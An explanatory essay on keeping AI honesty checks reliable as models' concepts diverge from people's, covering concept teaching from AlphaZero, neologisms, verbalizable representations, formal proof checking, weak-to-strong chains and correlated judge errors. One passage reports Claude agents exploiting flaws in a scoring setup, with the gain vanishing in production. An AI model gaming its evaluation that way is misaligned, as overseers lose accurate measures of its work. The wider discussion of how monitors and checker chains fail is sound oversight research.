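The security staff have never thought in terms of recoverable records, so they can't learn from a probe's score what the successor has noticed about the outside firm. A crosscoder might reveal a feature that the successor has and its predecessor lacks, but somebody would still have to work out what the feature means. The staff could learn the new concept from examples or adopt a new word for it. They could also do without the concept and ask the model only for conclusions they can check using concepts they already have.

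### Teaching a concept through examples

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters by example.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers chose positions where two versions from late in its training disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that, after every move t,

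v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and the weaker continuation. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that qualified, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. Suppose the preferred line's activations exceed the weaker line's by (0.6, −0.1, 0.2) after one move and by (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) after two. The direction (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line higher both times, so it may encode the reason for the plan.

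Two filters removed most of these directions. For the teachability filter, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

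To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and broke each collection down into basic directions. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original set. Concepts that pass this filter may still include ideas that people already had. One involved a bishop move that provokes a pawn weakness, an idea human players already knew. Schut and colleagues thought the new part might be a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible.

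Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the percentages are based on few answers.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Correct answers |
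|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. One of the student networks had trained on random AlphaZero positions, but none of the grandmasters did, so they may have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

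At least one lesson failed. It was meant to teach the player to value space over material. The player had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to hold on to extra material.

The security staff could learn about recoverable records in the same way, by studying pairs of cases that the successor treats differently and then predicting how it would classify new ones. Success would show that they could predict the model on similar cases. But with only four test cases per concept, as in the chess study, they might succeed by using a different concept that happened to give the same answers. The researchers chose the examples for AlphaZero, whereas a successor that chose its own could leave out the most revealing ones. Some of the concepts that failed the teachability filter may have been noise, but others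 may have been real and too hard to teach, and overseers would want to know about those.

### Giving a concept a name

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts without naming them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. A good word leaves out enough detail to apply in many cases but keeps enough to distinguish some situations from others, and people can combine it with existing words.

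Using a new word also helps overseers avoid assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write *sentiment* with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ. Overseers could mark "tampered" in the same way whenever they install a successor. The label would discourage them from assuming that the meaning had stayed the same, though it wouldn't explain how it had changed.

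One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but say it would be as cumbersome as describing a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a good reason to name a concept people already understand. It helps less with concepts they don't understand, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

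*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model can itself explain a new word added to its vocabulary. A language model receives each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and adjusted only that token's embedding until "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap, produced the behaviour they wanted. They did this for seven behaviours, with 2,100 training examples for each.

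They then asked Gemma what each new word meant. It described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although no training example had explained the word. To check such a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples that the definition closes:

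score = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A definition that cut the average to two sentences would close 40.9 of the 41.7 sentences between them, for a score of 98%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, wrote the full descriptions in the table by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

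| Behaviour | New word | Full description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the full descriptions worked well, but the one for frequent use of "like" failed. Gemma's synonyms for that word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had started its embedding from that of "single", so Gemma was probably describing the starting word rather than what the embedding had come to mean. Its synonyms for the wrong-answer word, which also began as "single", were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". Even the 32% may overstate Gemma's self-knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini relied on how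 often Gemma's replies contained "like" rather than on Gemma's description of the word.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a definition is accurate, either. The description of wrong answers scored 127%, but it also called for random characters and misspellings. Plug-in evaluation measures one chosen effect, so a definition can pass it and still have the wrong scope.

The most worrying result for overseers involves the word "lack", which Gemma offered as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers in an earlier, informal experiment. A person would be unlikely to guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, yet asking for one cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. An older model that checked a newer one's definitions might therefore approve a word that people would misunderstand.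 Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so it isn't clear how widely models share such synonyms.

People had defined nearly all these behaviours in advance, so the experiments provide little evidence about concepts people lack. The closest exception was a new word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. A computer can measure that property, though people may not be able to describe what such answers have in common. Gemma's answers had the property 67% of the time when it was prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when it was shown five examples. The method doesn't let a model produce the new words itself, so overseers could use one in a question, but the model couldn't use it to volunteer a report.

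### What a model can put into words

A successor's existing vocabulary may also limit which of its representations it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, looks for the representations that a model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the study for a general audience.

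The method is called the *Jacobian lens*. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, to separate what the model is generally able to say from what it happens to say in one context. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all tokens are

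W × J × h

where h is the activation at some layer, J is the average effect of small changes in h on the final layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that the model is disposed to say.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

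They then recorded the model's activation for many concepts and split each activation into a part made from a few lens directions, which contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. In further swaps, the researchers counted a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the small part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions, its success rate fell to zero.

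Variance measures how much of an activation a component takes up, not how many facts it contains, so this figure doesn't mean that the model can't report 93% of what it knows. Much of the remainder may encode the same concepts in forms suited to other tasks, and the model can put some of the remainder into words when asked. In one example, the model read a passage that needed a past-tense continuation. When asked only to predict the next word, it chose a suitable one, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When asked when the events took place, "past" appeared. A model can therefore use information without having the word for it ready, and overseers may get the word only if they know which question to ask.

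The study can't show how much of the remainder has no word. The basic lens has one direction per token, so a concept without a token can't appear under its own name. Extensions cover multi-token words and phrases, but these still come from existing language. The successor's estimate of who could recover which records might appear as "leak" or "access", or not at all. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open one.

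A model trained to describe activations in full sentences would not be limited to one word. But it would be a reporter in ARC's sense and have the same weakness, because it could get a perfect training score by always choosing the nearest familiar phrase. A better test would be whether someone can use the description to predict how the model that produced the activations behaves on new inputs.

### Checking a conclusion reached by unfamiliar means

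In mathematics, people can check a conclusion without sharing the ideas that led to it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. One claim, listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. Mathematicians haven't confirmed this, but specialists know exactly what it means, even if the proof is strange.

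Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. This version states the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof, and a computer checks that every step follows by fixed rules. The check would still work if a proof introduced a hundred new objects that nobody had any intuition for. Checking is necessary, since a day after the release OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

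Lean can't check whether a formal theorem is the one people intended. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, found such a mistake in a problem OpenAI published. The formal version said f(x) = bx + a where it should have said g(x) = bx + a. If the problem also states that f(x) = ax + b and that a and b are different, setting x to 0 gives b = a, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any answer.

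Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, but need not read the proof. For an earlier release of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, and that staff helped formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness.

Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than following a long proof, but a difference in concepts can still do harm there. A successor might prove that no outsider has access to the customer database, with "access" defined as having an account with permission to open it. Lean would accept the proof even while the outside firm collected the records through the chatbot. The staff could ask for a definition that limited what anyone could infer from the chatbot's replies, but only if they had already thought of that danger.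 A formal proof lets people rely on reasoning they find unfamiliar, but it doesn't supply a concept that is missing from their question. Its conclusions about the world also depend on assumptions, such as that the database software matches its formal description.

Checking a proof is also not enough to understand it, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the proofs and called for funding to help researchers understand such results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to fit the work into existing mathematics.

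### Whether explanations can keep up

The biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, worries that humans may never understand what AI systems discover. The systems might express their discoveries in concepts that don't correspond to ours, and in forms suited to other AI systems. Useful findings could then be lost among millions of pages that no human institution can interpret. Carter draws on Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists took generations to adopt new concepts, whereas AI systems might go through such changes in months.

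Carter's main precedent is chess, where the best engines often make moves that people can't fully understand. The AlphaZero study suggests that people can partly catch up, since four grandmasters learned to predict more of its moves. But the researchers had first discarded over 98% of the concepts they extracted, and the grandmasters were among the best players in the world. Teaching ordinary security staff might be harder, or easier if the concepts are simpler than AlphaZero's.

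Carter recommends improving explanation alongside discovery, through systems designed to explain findings and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. This seems worth pursuing, because advances that help AI systems make discoveries should also help them explain. But it may not be enough, because ARC's argument that training can find useful variables with less computation than people need to understand them would apply to these systems too. Their developers would also need a way to reward good explanations over merely convincing ones.

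People can sometimes rely on a result they can't explain. Carter notes that millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Doctors can trust it because trials measured its effects on patients in familiar terms. The security staff could likewise hire testers to work from outside the company and recover as many records as they can, then compare the results with the successor's estimates. The staff wouldn't need to understand how the model made those estimates, but they would have to think of testing for recovered records instead of counting accounts.

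## Carrying honesty checks through a chain of generations

Hiring testers to attack the database is expensive, and the security staff would have to do it again for every new model. They could instead check only the first model thoroughly, then use each model to help check the next. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call this *bootstrapping* in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and describe it as a long-standing idea in alignment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related proposal from 2018, recursive reward modelling, in which models that predict people's preferences give feedback to other models and so help train more capable ones.

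A chain of checks is attractive because each step is small. People may be unable to understand the tenth model, but the ninth is only slightly less capable and may share most of its concepts. However, the meaning of a report could change a little at each step. If the second model learns what "access" means from the first model's answers, and the third learns it from the second's, the staff have compared only the first model's use of the word with their own.

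A chain can fail even when concepts stay the same. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies a process in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then joins the trusted side for the next step. When the stronger system was 400 Elo points ahead, a lead that in chess means scoring about ten points in every eleven games, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for a debate game and 9% to 14% for three others. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

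### How losses add up

Translation loss, the uncertainty that remains about the old concepts once the new model's state is known, has a useful property in a chain. Let O₀ be the state of the world as the staff's ontology represents it, and let O₁, O₂ and so on be the same state as each successive model represents it. For two steps,

H(O₀ | O₂) ≤ H(O₀, O₁ | O₂) = H(O₁ | O₂) + H(O₀ | O₁, O₂) ≤ H(O₁ | O₂) + H(O₀ | O₁)

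The first inequality holds because uncertainty about two things together is at least as great as uncertainty about one of them. The equality splits the joint uncertainty into the part about O₁ and whatever remains about O₀ once O₁ is known. The final inequality holds because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. Repeating the argument for n steps gives

H(O₀ | Oₙ) ≤ H(O₀ | O₁) + H(O₁ | O₂) + … + H(Oₙ₋₁ | Oₙ)

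The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the losses at each step. Ten steps that lose 0.02 bits each lose at most 0.2 bits altogether.

The loss in bits limits the error rate. Suppose the last model's state leaves a probability p for the less likely answer to a yes-or-no question. The best readout gives the likelier answer and is wrong with probability p. The uncertainty in that state is at least 2p bits, so the average error rate is at most half the loss, which is 10% for a loss of 0.2 bits. It reaches 10% if both answers are equally likely in a fifth of the cases and the rest are certain. If every case is equally uncertain, the error rate is about 3%.

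The bound applies only if each step starts from what the previous step measured. Suppose the first model distinguishes all eight states of the vault camera, so its state determines whether anyone has tampered and the loss is zero. But it reports "tampered" whenever the camera has no live view. The second model represents only whether there is a live view. It reproduces the first model's reports perfectly, so the developers again measure zero loss. But the second model's state leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty about tampering. The developers measured the first model's full state at one step and only its reports at the next. If they had used its reports both times, they would have found the 0.45 bits at the first step.

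The sum can also be too pessimistic, because models learn from the world as well as from their predecessors. Suppose the function model, which can't tell whether an intruder or a storm cut the power, comes between two models that can. The answer is still in the last model's state. Translating that state through the function model's concepts loses the answer, but translating it directly into the staff's concepts could keep it.

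### How a rare event disappears

An allowance of 0.02 bits per step is an average over all cases, so a single step can stay within it and still lose a rare event entirely. An event with a probability of 0.1%, like the theft of the diamond in the earlier example, carries only about 0.011 bits, or about half the allowance. Any event rarer than about one case in 520 can be lost without exceeding the allowance. If stolen passwords account for one case in a thousand, a model that always answers "No" when asked whether anyone is using one is right 99.9% of the time.

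Later checks won't reveal the loss if they compare each model's reports only with those of the previous model. Once one model has stopped reporting stolen passwords, its successors can match its reports perfectly and show no loss. A chain of ten models could stop reporting a different kind of intrusion at each step and still pass every test.

Developers can reduce this problem by changing the mix of test cases. If half the cases involve stolen passwords, losing the distinction means losing a full bit, and an allowance of 0.02 bits keeps the best readout's error rate to at most 1% per step. The bound holds for any mix, as long as every step uses the same mix. But the developers still have to think of each rare event that matters.

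### Training strong models on weak models' labels

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the best-known experiments on whether a weak overseer can train a stronger model. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct answers. They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

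PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student it trains scores 75%, and the same student model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which they call *weak-to-strong generalization*. They also tested chains, in which each student labelled data for the next.

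| Task | PGR with one step | Effect of using a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even for very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement in early tests |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No improvement in early tests |

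The chain helped in chess, where one large step worked badly and several small ones worked better. The preference result seems more relevant to honesty checks, because the right answer about preferences depends on human judgement, as it does for "access". Burns and colleagues didn't know why preferences were so much harder than the language questions, so the result is a reason for caution rather than evidence that chains lose human concepts.

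These models are now old, but a newer experiment also found that chains help in chess. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a teacher's activations whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. They then trained students only on the labels with the highest estimates. Their chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

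| Labels used to train the 14-billion-parameter model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| From the 0.6-billion model, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| From an unfiltered chain | 39.1% |
| From the 0.6-billion model, filtered | 44.1% |
| From an 8-billion model trained without a chain, filtered | 46.1% |
| From a filtered chain | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 40.0% |

The chain added one percentage point without the filter and about four with it. But the filter has to learn from correct answers, so people's knowledge of the right moves entered the process from outside the chain. The filter also worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, and it favoured easier puzzles. Unfiltered puzzles with the same mix of difficulty helped the smaller students but not the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, so the preference for easier puzzles doesn't explain the filter's benefit for the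 largest students. In an honesty check, a filter like this could discard the rare and disputed cases that matter most.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a higher PGR on a chat dataset, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and a team of Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain then disappeared in production. Anthropic argues that a general solution would allow bootstrapping to problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. Developers could not calculate the PGR for those problems, because it requires correct answers.

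### The intended concept or the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers.

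Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of smaller models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model could answer after training on correct answers, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. Such students had evidently learned to do more than imitate their supervisors.

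Researchers disagree about why this works. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several existing explanations, including the student's greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, and stopping its training early. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the labels as drawing out a feature the strong model already has. If that is right, success depends on whether the successor has the overseers' concept. If it doesn't, labels for "access" could draw out the nearest feature it has, such as its estimate of recoverable records.

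Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is a good method if people want the student's own classification. After an ontology shift, however, it could lead the successor to favor its new concept over labels that are correct under the old one. A student that disagrees with its supervisor might be correcting an error or using a concept differently, and the experimenters could tell which only because they had the correct answers.

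Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for students that learn in a simple linear way. Such a student copies the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If a predecessor misses stolen passwords because it looks only at accounts, a successor with the concept of an account can easily copy that error. Keeping the old concepts could therefore make old mistakes easier to inherit.

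Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't enough to identify which errors the student has copied. They construct two situations in which the supervisors and all their answers are identical, but the truth differs. A student taught by one of the supervisors has a squared error 3 lower than its teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Comparing several supervisors doesn't help, because an error they all share doesn't show up in their disagreements.

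Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their large models had not learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. The pretraining data also contained human discussion of many of the tasks. Every task had answers that people could state, so the experiments tested whether a stronger model can recover a human distinction from flawed labels, but not whether it keeps that distinction after developing a better one.

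### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A predecessor is useful as a checker only if it notices errors that its successor makes. Goel and colleagues measure how far two models make the same mistakes by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

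Suppose a predecessor and its successor each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time and are both wrong 1% of the time, so the predecessor's answers differ from nine out of ten of its successor's wrong answers. If κ is 0.5, they agree 91% of the time and are both wrong 5.5% of the time. The predecessor's answers then match more than half of its successor's wrong answers, although both models are still 90% accurate.

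Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. They asked nine models to mark other models' exam answers without seeing the correct answers. The marks correlated with similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A predecessor that judges candidate successors might therefore prefer one that preserves its mistakes to one that corrects them.

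Students also learned less from weak supervisors that were more similar to them. The correlation between similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A check that replaces the predecessor with another company's model may therefore be less independent than it appears.

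A successor that closely resembles its predecessor in the chain is easier to translate, and old probes are more likely to work on it, but the predecessor is less likely to detect the successor's errors. A very different model could provide a more independent check, but its answers might not mean the same thing as the predecessor's.

Models can share a concept without making the same mistakes, so the conflict isn't absolute. Two doctors can agree on what a fracture is while one examines an X-ray and the other examines the patient. Developers could similarly train two models to use "access" in the same way, then give one the account records and the other the chatbot's traffic. Giving the models different evidence may work better than giving them different architectures, since Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more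 varied.

### What could keep the chain reliable

Four remedies address different failures, and none has a full test over several generations of frontier models.

| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each generation directly to human concepts | New human labels for every model | Small changes of meaning that add up | Tested on cases people can label |
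| Keep old models as interpreters | Storing and running them | A familiar word that a successor uses differently | Parts tested between pairs of models, but not as a lasting arrangement |
| Test again against physical outcomes | Staging events and measuring what happens | Errors that people and all the models share | Tested where experimenters knew the outcome |
| Require each successor to document changed concepts | Staff time to check the list | Changes nobody had planned to test for | Proposed only, though researchers have tested whether models can explain new words |

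Direct translation measures H(O₀ | Oₙ) without relying on the sum of ten earlier measurements. The chess results concern training, so they are not evidence for checking honesty through a chain. Developers can train a model through a chain and still check the final result directly, as the chess researchers did when they scored every student against known solutions. However, people may no longer be able to label the cases where the newest model differs from them, which makes direct checking difficult.

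An old model can label far more cases than people can, and it still uses words as it did when the staff checked it. But it can't label cases by a distinction it never learned, and it may share its successors' errors. Consulting several old models is of limited help. The Alignment Research Center points out that requiring several reporters to agree is useful only if at least one already translates directly. Otherwise, the requirement may favour reporters that all simulate the same human. Backward-compatible training could keep old probes usable without necessarily preserving the concepts behind them.

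Physical outcomes provide evidence from outside the chain. If a model makes no errors on about 3,000 randomly chosen cases with known outcomes, the staff can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below one in a thousand. But an event that occurs in 0.1% of cases would appear in only about three of those 3,000, so staging such events is more efficient. If the model correctly reports all 59 staged break-ins, the staff can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of break-ins of that kind.

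Li and Cai give some reason to think the number of outcomes needed may be manageable. In their linear setting, choosing how much to trust each of ten supervisors leaves at most nine unknown quantities, however large the student is. But outcomes can also mislead if a model can interfere with the instruments that record them. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible but doubt that this would remain enough against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

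Documentation is probably the easiest remedy to try. Developers could run the old and new models on the same cases and list those where their answers differ, which wouldn't depend on the successor describing itself honestly. The successor would then explain each difference, and staff could test the explanation by using it to predict answers to new cases. In the database example, however, both models answer "No" about the outside firm, so that case wouldn't appear on the list. To find it, developers would also have to compare the models' activations, because only the successor's activations represent that the firm can recover the records.
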